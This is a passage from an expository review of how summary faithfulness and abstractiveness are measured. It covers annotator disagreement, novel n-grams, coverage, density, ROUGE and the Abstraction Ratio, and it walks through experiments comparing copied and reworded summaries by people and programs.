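The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, even though researchers would normally take their kappa of 0.85 as a sign of reliable labels. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her "Karen", but the summary says the man who turned her down called her that. The mistake is obvious once someone points it out, but only the freelancers with GPT-4's list caught it.

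The list also led to mistakes. The third group flagged 65 summaries, but 15 of them had no real error. The researchers did not filter the errors from the first two methods in the same way, so we can't tell from the totals how many false alarms those methods produced.

Subbiah and colleagues told the annotators to ignore commentary about a story's themes. The kappa of 0.85 therefore mainly measures agreement about the plot, and provides little evidence about whether people agree on what a story means.

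In *Reading Subtext* (2024), Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues had nine writers rate summaries of their own unpublished stories, 25 in all, by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. A summary earned the top score for analysis if it touched on themes, feelings or interpretations that the writer had hoped to communicate. Writers could also mark an interpretation as unsupported by the story. The writers found factual mistakes in more than half of each model's summaries.

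A writer knows the story better than any hired annotator and can recognize a subtle misreading at once. But a story can support an interpretation that its author did not intend, so another careful reader might accept what the writer rejects. Because only one person judged each story, the study can't show how often this happened. Its published kappa of 0.51 measures only how consistently three researchers sorted 60 known errors into categories such as "feeling" and "causation".

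### When copied sentences mislead

Raters also have to make inferences when a summary contains only copied text, because readers connect neighboring sentences. The table lists the five problems that Zhang and colleagues looked for in extractive summaries. Some summaries had more than one.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "they" refers to something different in the summary than in the article | 3.9% |
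| Incomplete coreference | A word such as "they" has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A connecting word or sentence fragment suggests a link that the article does not make | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A connecting word such as "but", or a fragment, lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The choice of sentences gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

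A copied sentence can mislead readers if the summary leaves out what its pronoun refers to. In one example, an article reports that Mexico detained a North Korean cargo ship after it ran aground, and that North Korea demanded the release of the ship and its crew. The article later explains that the crew members are free and staying at a hotel, and then says, "They will soon be sent back to North Korea". The summary copies that sentence but omits the one about the hotel. "They" now appears to mean the ship and the crew, so a reader would conclude that Mexico had agreed to return the ship.

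The risk depends heavily on how a program chooses what to copy. Programs that took the first three sentences of each article had only about 5 problems per 100 summaries, since those sentences already belonged together. A method that joined fragments from different places had about 104 per 100. Copying from several notes in a medical record carries a similar risk. For example, "He stopped taking it in March" becomes dangerous if the summary places it after a sentence about a different drug.

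To find out whether copying is still safer than rewording, researchers need experiments that vary the amount of copying.

### Careless annotators or real disagreement

Annotators may disagree because some overlook an error, or because they have different standards for what follows from a text. In the *STORYSUMM* study, much of the disagreement clearly came from oversight. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, accepted 97% of the summaries as faithful. Freelancers from another site, Upwork, accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted 45% on the same task. A difference that large is hard to explain by standards alone, especially since many of the missed errors were about who did what.

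Other disagreements are hard to attribute to carelessness. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators who had seen each other's answers resolved their disagreements about pronouns and connecting words, but still disagreed about nearly half of the summaries that either of them considered misleading. These remaining disagreements were about the impression a summary gave, which is closer to the judgment a rater makes about a synthesis.

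The readers in the study by Kim and colleagues were also consistent with themselves. In all 46 pairs of claims that were compared because they had the same meaning but came from different summaries, the reader had given both claims the same label. Matching labels were more likely because most claims about these books were faithful, but a careless reader would probably have labeled at least one pair inconsistently.

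Sometimes an evaluator could either have missed an error or have seen the inference and accepted it. One story in the *STORYSUMM* set is about a stray terrier who believes his name is Tomorrow because a girl says "I'll see you tomorrow" with feeling. The summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow". The researchers counted this as an error that the freelancers had missed, since a reader can tell that the dog has misunderstood. But a freelancer might have noticed the misunderstanding and still thought it fair to use the name the dog gives himself.

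People can also agree that a sentence is open to dispute. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, linguists read summaries of meetings and decided whether each sentence was too ambiguous to evaluate. Two experts then reviewed their answers and made the final decisions. Kappa was about 0.73, though the review probably raised it. Like the abstraction check on the PDSQI-9, this keeps the question of whether something can be scored separate from the score itself.

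Disagreements about events seem to come more from raters overlooking something in the source, while disagreements about interpretations and overall impressions come more from differing standards. A hospital could test this by showing its raters the relevant passages after they score a summary and asking them to score it again. If they disagreed because a physician had missed a test result, the disagreement should disappear. If two physicians still disagree about whether "poorly controlled" needs support from the notes, more careful reading won't help, and the hospital has to decide how much medical knowledge a summary may assume.

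The second scores need caution because people can agree on a wrong answer. In one of the Reddit stories, a woman says that a curse placed on her father ruined her own life. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call her a victim of the curse, and the freelancers accepted this. The hospital should therefore keep the scores its physicians gave before they saw anyone else's opinion.

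## Measuring copying by counting shared words

Researchers often measure how abstractive a summary is by counting the words it shares with its source, because a computer can do this in a fraction of a second and gets the same count every time. But the count doesn't measure whether a conclusion is sound, which is what raters usually disagree about.

### New word sequences, coverage and density

The simplest measure is the share of a summary's word sequences that don't appear in the source text. Researchers call these sequences "novel n-grams". An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, so "dry cough" is a 2-gram.

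share of new sequences = sequences in the summary that do not occur in the source ÷ all sequences of that length in the summary

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced two measures based on copied fragments. A program reads the summary from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the source. It marks that run as a fragment and continues with the next word after it. If there is no match, the word counts as new. The program then calculates:

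coverage = total number of words in fragments ÷ words in the summary

density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ words in the summary

If a 10-word summary copies one fragment of three words and one of four, its coverage is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16) ÷ 10 = 2.5. Squaring the lengths gives extra weight to long fragments, so a ten-word summary copied as one unbroken run has a density of 10, compared with 1 if its words were copied one at a time from different places.

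To see what these measures register, consider an invented note: "The patient started lisinopril in March. A dry cough began in April. The chest X-ray was normal." Lisinopril lowers blood pressure, and a dry cough is a well-known side effect. Here are five possible summaries:

- Copy: "The patient started lisinopril in March. A dry cough began in April."
- Paraphrase: "The individual commenced lisinopril during March. An unproductive cough appeared during April."
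- Synthesis in the note's words: "A dry cough began in April, probably because the patient started lisinopril in March."
- Reversed synthesis: "The patient started lisinopril in March, probably because a dry cough began in April."
- Synthesis in new words: "Lisinopril is the likely cause of the cough."

The scores below ignore punctuation and capital letters.

| Summary | New words | New word pairs | Coverage | Density |
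|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 100% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Synthesis in the note's words | 14% | 23% | 0.86 | 5.1 |
| Reversed synthesis | 14% | 23% | 0.86 | 5.1 |
| Synthesis in new words | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paraphrase scores as more abstractive than either synthesis on every measure except new word pairs, where it ties with the last one. But the physician learns nothing from it that isn't in the copy. The synthesis in the note's words uses only two new words, but it includes an explanation that could lead the physician to change the drug.

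The reversed synthesis gets exactly the same scores as the sensible version, even though a cough in April can't be the reason for a prescription in March. Grusky and colleagues recognized that a writer could rearrange an article's words to express ideas that aren't in it. Density helps detect this when the words are thoroughly shuffled, but here each half of the sentence remains intact.

Synthesis and new wording often occur together, since a writer who draws a conclusion may need a word such as "cause" that the source lacks. But an evaluator can't tell from a high score for new wording whether the new words express a conclusion, replace the source's words or introduce a mistake.

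### When researchers treat new words as synthesis

Some researchers still treat these scores as evidence of synthesis. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, compared researchers' short summaries of biomedical papers with summaries by five language models that anyone can download. On average, 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the paper's abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. Lyu and Ke concluded that people have an edge in "synthesizing information with original language".

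The figures support the part about original language. But the models received only the abstract, while the researchers wrote their summaries as bibliography notes and had presumably read more. Some of the researchers' new words may come from the rest of the paper. An opening such as "This paper shows how" can also add new words without any inference.

The measures can give opposite results on whether a language model copies more than people do. In *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026) describe the share of new word sequences as a proxy for "abstractive synthesis". They compared abstracts that a language model wrote for biomedical articles with the human-written originals. The model copied more by the share of new word pairs, which was about 40% against 50% in the human abstracts, but less by density, which was 4.7 against 6.7. The human authors seem to have mixed long verbatim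 passages with entirely new wording, while the model took most of its words from the article in shorter runs.

*SCURank* (2026), a paper on training summarization programs, interprets lower coverage and density as a sign that a program has learned to capture "semantic content" instead of copying, but errors can lower them too. In *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), a simple program produced more new word sequences than an improved one, partly because it made things up. One article said Nigeria's incoming administration was confident it could thwart criminals. The simple program wrote that the administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy", a mistake that made its summary look more abstractive.

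### Sorting sentences by how they were made

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) used a more detailed approach in *FEQA*, sorting summary sentences by how much they copied and from how many source sentences. They ordered the classes from least to most abstractive and put each sentence in the first class that fit.

| Class | What the summary sentence contains |
|---|---|
| Sentence extraction | A whole source sentence |
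| Span extraction | An unbroken part of one source sentence |
| Word extraction | One source sentence with some words deleted |
| Perfect fusion | Pieces of two or more source sentences, joined in their original order |

For example, "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" is a word extraction if his name and the number appear in the same source sentence, and a perfect fusion if one sentence names him and the next is "He has almost 60,000 followers on Instagram". In the second case, the writer has to make a small inference about who "he" is, which a count of new words would not detect.

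The scheme still doesn't identify synthesis. The sentence "A dry cough began in April, probably because the patient started lisinopril in March" fits none of the classes, since it adds two words and changes the order. The paraphrase of the same note doesn't fit any of them either, so both would fall into the group of reworded sentences.

Durmus and colleagues applied the scheme to two collections of news articles. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail are bullet points from the two news sites, and each reference in XSum is the introductory sentence of a BBC article. About 13% of the CNN/DailyMail reference sentences were copied from a single source sentence, with or without deletions, according to the published table, though the text gives the figure as "almost half". The improved program from *Get To The Point* produced 85% of its sentences this way. None of the XSum references or the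 summaries by programs trained on XSum fell into the first three classes.

Durmus and colleagues did not report how often each class contained errors. They left whole sentences and unbroken spans out of the error check because they considered these very likely to be faithful. For each program and collection, online workers judged 200 of the remaining sentences that made sense on their own. The table shows the average share of workers who considered a sentence faithful.

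| Collection | Program | New three-word sequences | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator (*Get To The Point*) | 13% | 70% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 50% | 68% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Bottom-Up | 42% | 64% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BertSum | 39% | 95% |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 97% | 40% |
| XSum | TConvS2S | 99% | 39% |
| XSum | BertSum | 98% | 61% |

Durmus and colleagues describe a trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness, which fits the difference between the two collections. But on CNN/DailyMail, BertSum used three times as many new sequences as the pointer-generator and was much more faithful, so a better program can evidently reword more and make fewer mistakes. Programs trained on XSum may also have learned to add facts, as the BBC's journalists often did.

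The workers agreed less about the XSum sentences. On average, 70% to 72% of them chose the majority answer, compared with 76% to 95% on CNN/DailyMail.

Programs trained on XSum erred mostly by inventing information, while those trained on CNN/DailyMail erred mostly by joining pieces of the article incorrectly. One program trained on CNN/DailyMail produced the sentence "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." The article reports her death in one sentence and gives March 5, 1898 as her date of birth in the next. Every word of the summary is in the article, so its coverage is 1, and its density is 5.2. It also meets the table's definition of a perfect fusion, even though it is false.

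### Why matching a reference can reward copying

ROUGE, the best-known automatic measure of summary quality, compares a summary with a reference summary instead of the source. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. Researchers often combine the share of the summary that matches the reference with the share of the reference that matches the summary. For single words, the result is:

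ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference for the lisinopril note is "Lisinopril is the likely cause of the cough." The copy doesn't give this explanation, but it shares three words with the reference ("lisinopril", "the" and "cough") and gets a ROUGE score of 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30. The synthesis in the note's words reaches the same conclusion as the reference, but it shares only those three words and is two words longer than the copy, so it scores lower, at 6 ÷ 22, or 0.27.

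Copying has a much larger advantage when the reference is copied from the source. If the reference is the first two sentences of the note, the copy scores 1, the paraphrase 0.42 and the short synthesis 0.30. In that case, a program that picks the right passage loses credit for each word it changes.

Grusky and colleagues found the same pattern in real news summaries when they tested using an article's first three sentences as its summary. The average ROUGE-1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 53 when the reference summaries copied heavily from the article, 25 when they copied moderately and 14 when they used mostly new language.

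See and colleagues explain that an article can be summarized in many valid ways, since summaries can differ in both what they include and how they word it. A program can't predict which wording the reference summary will use, so keeping the article's original words is safer. For an article on people smuggling, the reference was "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The researchers' alternative, "smugglers profit from desperate migrants", was also valid but would have scored zero because it shares no words with the reference.

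A high ROUGE score doesn't guarantee a readable summary either. Grusky and colleagues tested a method that strung together every fragment of the reference summary that was copied from the article. It scored 88 on ROUGE-1, far above any real program, but human raters liked its summaries less than those of most programs.

*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, hypothesizes that overlap measures work less well for languages in which more than 35% of a summary's words are new.

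### The Abstraction Ratio

ROUGE does not measure how much a summary copies from its source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, proposed a measure that does, and that also takes the reference into account. Let *c* be the share of a text's words, or word pairs, that also occur in the source. The Abstraction Ratio is:

(1 − *c* of the summary)³ ÷ (1 − *c* of the reference)³

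Adding 0.00000001 to the denominator prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means the summary and the reference have the same share of new wording. A ratio below 1 means the summary copies more than the reference, and a ratio above 1 means it copies less.

Cubing magnifies differences, so a summary with twice as much new wording as its reference gets a ratio of 8. Katwe and colleagues chose the exponent because it separated programs well in their tests. They also defined separate scores for the summary and the reference. Unlike the ratio, these scores account for length, because they multiply the cubed term by an average of the text's length and the source's length.

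They classify summaries by the ratio for word pairs. A ratio above 2 means a high risk of hallucination, 1.2 to 2 a moderate risk, 0.8 to 1.2 a balanced summary, and anything lower a summary that is too extractive. Small differences in the share of new word pairs can move a summary from one band to another. If half of the reference's word pairs are new, a summary is balanced only if between about 46% and 53% of its word pairs are new, and it reaches the high-risk threshold at 63%.

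Katwe and colleagues tested four programs on 50 articles from each collection:

| Collection | Program | Median ratio, words | Median ratio, word pairs | High-risk summaries, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Pegasus | 0.51 | 0.92 | 3 |
| XSum | MT5 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 2 |
| XSum | BART | About 0 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| XSum | DistilBart | About 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Pegasus | 3.74 | 1.44 | 22 |
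| CNN/DailyMail | MT5 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 10 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BART | About 0 | 0.003 | 2 |
| CNN/DailyMail | DistilBart | About 0 | 0.006 | 1 |

The ratio clearly separates BART and DistilBart, which copied nearly everything, from the other two programs, which didn't. BART and DistilBart had been trained on CNN/DailyMail and kept copying when they summarized BBC articles. Pegasus had been trained to write XSum's one-sentence introductions, so its high ratios on CNN/DailyMail may largely reflect a difference in style between the two collections.

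### Whether a high ratio means hallucination

Katwe and colleagues write that the ratio "correctly identifies" the Pegasus summaries that need human verification. But nobody checked the summaries for errors, and the risk labels come entirely from the thresholds, so the experiment can't show that the 22 flagged summaries contained more hallucinations than the other 28.

The lisinopril note shows how the label can be wrong. When the synthesis in the note's words is the reference, the harmless paraphrase has a word-pair ratio of about 81, far into the high-risk range. The reversed synthesis has a ratio of exactly 1 and counts as balanced. Katwe and colleagues say they intended their measure to count paraphrasing as abstraction. That is reasonable for a measure of copying but a serious weakness in a test for false statements.

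They also note that the ratio correlates only weakly with ROUGE-1 (−0.28 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.10 on XSum), and argue that it supplies information about faithfulness that ROUGE lacks. A weak correlation shows that the two measures differ, but the researchers would have to compare the ratio with human judgments to show that the difference concerns faithfulness.

For *SummEval* (2020), three experts rated summaries that 16 programs wrote of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Ratings for factual consistency tended to be lower for programs that used more three-word sequences not found in the article (a rank correlation of −0.57) and higher for programs with higher density (0.65). *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) similarly suggests that on CNN/DailyMail even a small departure from the source may signal an error.

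This gives the hallucination reading some support for articles of that kind. But the correlations in *SummEval* compare whole programs, so they don't show that a single program's summaries are worse when they use more new wording. The correlations also depend partly on weak programs. The experts gave one abstractive program an average of 3.27 out of 5 for consistency, but versions of BART, T5 and Pegasus scored between 4.85 and 4.94, close to the 4.97 to 4.99 for programs that only copied sentences.

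On XSum, the ratio seems to miss errors. Katwe and colleagues rate all four programs as low risk, but in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), annotators found factual errors in 92% of programs' XSum summaries, compared with 43% on CNN/DailyMail. Maynez and colleagues judged only 26.9% of their best program's XSum summaries to be faithful. The latter two studies tested different and mostly older programs, so Pegasus may have done better, but its ratio doesn't show that it did.

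The formula limits how high the ratio can go. Durmus and colleagues found that about 85% of the word pairs in XSum references are new. A summary can't have more than 100% new pairs, so its ratio against such a reference can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.85³, or about 1.6. An entirely invented summary would therefore rate as a moderate risk at worst.

The paper is also inconsistent about what a high ratio means. By its definition, a ratio above 1 indicates more abstraction than the reference, but in the discussion, a program with a ratio far above 1 is described as "far less abstractive than the reference". The mistake may come from an earlier version of the formula, because a later passage puts the reference on top. For readers applying the ratio, the definition is a better guide than the sentence in the discussion. One table also lists Pegasus and MT5 as high risk on CNN/DailyMail, although their median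 ratios for word pairs are 1.44 and 0.40, both below the threshold of 2.

### Using a reference in place of an abstraction check

The Abstraction Ratio and the abstraction check on the PDSQI-9 are both meant to avoid requiring the same amount of abstraction for every source. The PDSQI-9 relies on a physician's decision, while the ratio relies on a reference. The more new wording the reference's writer used, the more the program is expected to use.

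The resemblance fails in the simplest case, where a record needs no abstraction. Suppose the reference and the program's summary both copy the facts exactly. A physician would record "not applicable" for synthesis, but the ratio is 0 divided by the tiny constant, which is 0, so the summary is classed as too extractive even though it matches the reference word for word. If the program instead changes enough words to make 5% of its word pairs new, the ratio rises to 12,500.

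A reference also shows how much its author reworded, not how much synthesis the source needed. A writer who replaces every "started" with "commenced" raises the expected amount of abstraction without drawing any conclusion. Another writer might state the most important conclusion almost entirely in the source's words, and a program that reworded more would then count as a risk under the ratio.

A closer substitute for the check would be to measure how much of the summary's new wording also appears in the reference. *BLooP* (2026), a paper on making language models copy more from the source, includes such a count. Its method produced fewer new word sequences, but a slightly larger share of them appeared in the reference. This count at least distinguishes new phrases that the reference's author used from other new phrases. But it has the same weakness as ROUGE, because a program that writes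 "drug side effect" gets no credit if the reference says "caused by lisinopril".

Using one reference also hides disagreement. The physicians who tested the PDSQI-9 were rarely unanimous about the need for abstraction. If one of them had written a reference for each record, that physician's choices would have counted as the correct amount of abstraction in the ratio. Asking several physicians to write references would show how much those choices vary, but it would take far more of their time than answering a yes-or-no question. A hospital also normally has no reference for a new patient's record.

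## Experiments that compare copied and reworded summaries

Counting copied words measures how much a summary copies, but not how well it serves a reader. To compare copied and reworded summaries, researchers have had people summarize articles without changing a word, and have adjusted programs to copy more or less of the same article. Copying usually made summaries more accurate, while the benefit of rewording depended on the source and the reader. Most of the programs tested are now several generations old, but the methods for comparing summaries fairly still apply.

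### Human summaries made only of copied sentences

In 2009 the Text Analysis Conference, a competition for text-processing programs, asked entrants to summarize sets of ten news articles in no more than 100 words. *HEXTAC* (Genest, Lapalme and Yousfi-Monod, 2009) describes an entry produced by people. Five computer scientists, including the three authors, made 88 summaries by copying whole sentences from the articles. They could reorder the sentences but not edit them. Each summary took about 20 minutes and usually used three to five of the roughly 232 sentences available.

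Assessors scored these summaries alongside the programs' entries and summaries that people wrote freely. The content score depends on how many points a summary shares with several human-written ones, with more credit for points that more of those writers included. The results here are for the standard summaries. Results were similar for a second set, which covered only new developments in each story.

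| Summaries | Content | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely written by people | 0.683 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Copied sentences chosen by people | 0.352 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Best program on each measure | 0.383 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The copied summaries scored 84% as high as the freely written ones on language but only about half as high on content. The main drawback of copying was therefore wasted space, because whole sentences include details that the summary doesn't need. Even so, the human extracts did better than all 52 competing programs, as Genest, Lapalme and Yousfi-Monod (2010) reported in a follow-up.

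Genest and colleagues concluded that pure extraction "will never come close" to abstraction. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the ban on editing also stopped participants from cutting a clause or replacing "he" with a name. They complained about both restrictions. Another complaint did concern synthesis, because the topics often called for a broad description or a list of related events, while each sentence in the articles supplied only one piece. None of the five participants was a native speaker of English or a professional summarizer.

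People who copied sentences still had to judge which ones to include. For 16 of the summaries, two people separately chose sentences from the same articles, and on average they had only 0.58 sentences in common out of 3.88. Some of that disagreement is harmless, because news articles on the same event repeat each other. But the five people also seem to have had different priorities. The one with the highest average content score (0.392) had the lowest overall score (4.1), and the one with the lowest content score (0.278) had the highest overall score (7.6). They mostly summarized different topics, which may explain part of the difference.

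### Reviews that agree and reviews that conflict

Carenini and Cheung (2008), in *Extractive vs. NLG-based Abstractive Summarization of Evaluative Text*, used 101 Amazon reviews of a DVD player to test whether abstraction helps more when the sources disagree. One copied sentence is enough to report that every customer likes the picture. But if half of them hate it, the summary needs a sentence saying that opinions are mixed, which no single customer is likely to have written.

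The researchers first needed a measure of disagreement. Annotators had rated each opinion in the reviews from −3 to +3. For each feature of the player, such as the picture, the measure is:

disagreement = *H*(*p*) × total strength ÷ maximum possible strength

Total strength is the sum of the ratings, ignoring their signs, and the maximum is three times the number of ratings. If *p* is the positive share of the total strength, then *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). *H*(*p*) is 1 when praise and criticism balance and 0 when all the opinions are on one side. Ratings of +3 and −3 therefore give a disagreement of 1, +1 and −1 give 0.33, and +1 and +3 give 0. The score for a set of reviews is an average over the features, giving more weight to those with more ratings.

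Carenini and Cheung picked five sets of 30 reviews that scored between 0.83 and 0.88, and five that scored 0. Twenty students each spent up to half an hour reading one set and then rated two summaries of it. One summary came from a program that copied sentences from the reviews, and the other from a program that filled in templates based on how the ratings were distributed, which produced sentences such as "Customers had mixed opinions about the Apex AD2600". For the same reviews, the copied summary began with a customer whose player had arrived broken, followed immediately by one who praised how solid it felt.

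The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Conflicting reviews: abstractive | Conflicting reviews: copied | Agreeing reviews: abstractive | Agreeing reviews: copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (average of five questions) | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Recall (important content included) | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Precision (unimportant content left out) | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
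| Accuracy | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Overall quality | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The abstractive summaries led by 1.4 points in overall quality when the reviews conflicted and by 0.5 when they agreed. On recall, they led by a full point when the reviews conflicted and tied when they agreed. One would expect this pattern if the need for abstraction depends on the source material, which is also the idea behind the PDSQI-9's abstraction check.

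The statistical support is weak, though. A direct test of whether the lead depended on disagreement found no significant effect for any group of questions. The researchers' one positive result (*p* = 0.035) comes from counting the questions on which the lead was larger for conflicting reviews, which was seven out of eight. This treats the questions as independent, but the same 20 students answered them all, and a student who liked a summary would probably rate it well on several. The students' stated preferences between the summaries also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of reviews (*p* = 0.62). One student preferred the copied summary for its links to the original reviews, despite rating the other at least as high on every other question.

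Synthesis also introduced errors. One student praised the abstractive program for trying to "synthesize the reviews" but complained that it reported agreement where there was none. People had the same difficulty. In a pilot study, one human summary reported that customers liked a certain feature and another that they disliked it, while the program reported mixed opinions.

### Forcing a program to copy less

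Carenini and Cheung's two programs differed in much more than how much they copied. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, kept the program the same and changed only its tendency to copy. They measured the result with a score called MINT:

MINT = 1 − harmonic mean of (*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄, *r*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of the summary's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the source, and *r* is the length of the longest common subsequence of words, as in ROUGE-L, divided by the length of the summary. The harmonic mean is an average that one low value pulls down sharply.

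MINT is sensitive to light editing. One of the paper's examples replaces "verdict" with "decision" and "which" with "that" in a 15-word sentence about a court. The other 13 words stay in order, but only 4 of the 12 four-word sequences are unchanged. The score is about 42% before a small correction to avoid zeros.

To make the program copy less, the researchers lowered the probability of any summary that contained copied runs of words. For each run of *L* words, they multiplied the probability by:

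2^(−*L*²/*h*²)

The setting *h* is the number of words in a copied run that halves the probability. With *h* = 4, copying ten words in a single run multiplies the probability by 0.013, while copying ten words one at a time multiplies it by 0.65 in total. A smaller *h* discourages copying more strongly, and inverting the penalty rewards copying.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to versions of BART trained on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Multi-News. They trained two versions on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles, with the articles cut to a total of 800 or 500 words. They tested 17 settings with 600 summaries each, for a total of 10,200. For every summary, three online workers judged whether the source supported one randomly chosen sentence. About 15% of the people who took the qualifying test passed it. When the researchers had one set of 600 judged again several weeks later,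 92.0% of the sentences were rated factual, compared with 91.2% the first time.

| Training collection | MINT, from most to least copying | Sentences judged factual | Estimate at a MINT of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 10% to 71% | 95% to 77% | 84% |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 27% to 76% | 82% to 54% | 69% |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 34% to 80% | 74% to 47% | 64% |
| XSum | 56% to 88% | 54% to 41% | 57% |

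Between the two ends of each range, factuality fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in MINT on CNN/DailyMail, 4 on XSum and 6 on Multi-News. Training also made a large difference, as the last column shows. At the same level of copying, the version trained on CNN/DailyMail was 28 points more factual than the one trained on XSum, although the XSum figure is extrapolated slightly beyond the tested range.

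In one example, an article reports that a panda cub made its debut in a five-minute live stream. A summary with a MINT of 67% reports this correctly. At 80%, the program writes that the cub was born that day and that the birth lasted five minutes. Rewording may not be the only cause of such mistakes. The penalty pushes the program away from its most probable words, which could cause errors that a writer who chose to reword would not make.

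Raters sometimes preferred summaries that copied less, even though these were less factual. With the milder penalty (*h* = 4), factuality on CNN/DailyMail dropped from 91% to 87%, but raters found the less copied version more informative in 46.5% of cases and the ordinary version in 36.5%. On XSum, where the ordinary version already copied little, raters showed no such preference, and about 65% of the ratings were ties.

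The researchers also proposed a combined score, (2 × factuality + MINT) ÷ 3, so that a program can't get the highest score just by copying. On CNN/DailyMail, this score rises from 66.7 for ordinary output to 74.7 under the strongest penalty for copying, while the share of unsupported sentences rises from 9% to 23%. Few hospitals would accept that many more unsupported sentences in return for more rewording. The double weight for factuality follows a convention and isn't based on any measurement of what readers value.

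### A control that copies equally

When a developer reports that a new training method makes summaries more faithful, the program may have become better at rewording, or it may just copy more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) designed a control to distinguish these explanations.

The researchers divided Gigaword, a collection of news sentences paired with headlines, into four groups by coverage, the share of a headline's words that come from the source. They trained a separate copy of BART on each group, with no other step to improve faithfulness. Three online workers judged each of 200 headlines from every model. The four results form a trade-off curve, which shows how much copying alone can improve faithfulness. The table also includes an ordinary BART trained on all the examples and two published methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation drops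 training examples that the model predicts very poorly, and the DAE method trains only on words that an automatic checker marks as supported.

| Program | Coverage | Judged faithful | Curve at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (least copying) | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Control 2 | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Control 3 | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Control 4 (most copying) | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
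| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE method | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |

The figures in the last column come from drawing straight lines between neighboring controls. Loss Truncation scores almost four points higher than ordinary BART, but this gain disappears when it is compared with a control that copies equally. The DAE method's gain disappears too. With only 200 headlines per program, a shortfall of about one point could be chance, so neither method is clearly worse than the controls. But the original comparison with ordinary BART can't show that either method made the program better at rewording.

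The researchers repeated the experiment with WikiHow, where each summary condenses a paragraph of instructions into one sentence. The DAE method was slightly above the curve and Loss Truncation was below it. The control is weaker here because the group with the most copying had longer paragraphs than the group with the least (92 words against 51) and shorter summaries (5.5 words against 7.6). A shorter summary has less room for mistakes, so some of the apparent effect of copying may be due to length. One of the paper's tables also seems to swap the WikiHow columns for coverage and faithfulness.

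Ladhak and colleagues found a way to beat the control. They had all four programs summarize each text, then used an automatic checker, trained on the human judgements, to choose the least copied version that it considered faithful. On Gigaword, the chosen headlines were 84.2% faithful with a coverage of 64.6%. The control curve gives about 81.7% at that coverage. When the researchers chose using the human judgements instead, faithfulness rose to 98%. This figure is inflated because they used the same judgements to choose and to score, but it suggests that at least one of the four versions was nearly always faithful.

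An example from WikiHow shows how less copying can improve a summary. The source paragraph advises people with bowel disease to drink water and sometimes to replace lost electrolytes with drinks such as Gatorade. Ordinary BART produced "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated." The selected version replaced "water" with the more general "fluids", which covers both pieces of advice.

Finished programs can also differ in accuracy when they reword to a similar degree. In the study by Dreyer and colleagues, BART and a program called Bottom-Up had almost the same score on MINT, a measure of rewording, at about 17% on CNN/DailyMail, but workers judged 91% of BART's sentences factual and only 67% of Bottom-Up's. A hospital that cares only about accuracy has no reason to discount a gain that comes from copying, but someone who wants to know whether a program has learned to reword accurately needs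 to control for how much it copies.

### Freelance writers and GPT-3

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, hired six freelance writers to summarize 100 news articles in about 50 words each. They compared these with summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The model copied far more, with a coverage of 0.92 and a density of 12.1, compared with 0.81 and 2.07 for the writers. In ten pairs the researchers analyzed by hand, the writers and the model both often combined sentences, but the writers replaced words and generalized much more. The writers never copied a whole sentence, although nobody had told them to avoid it.

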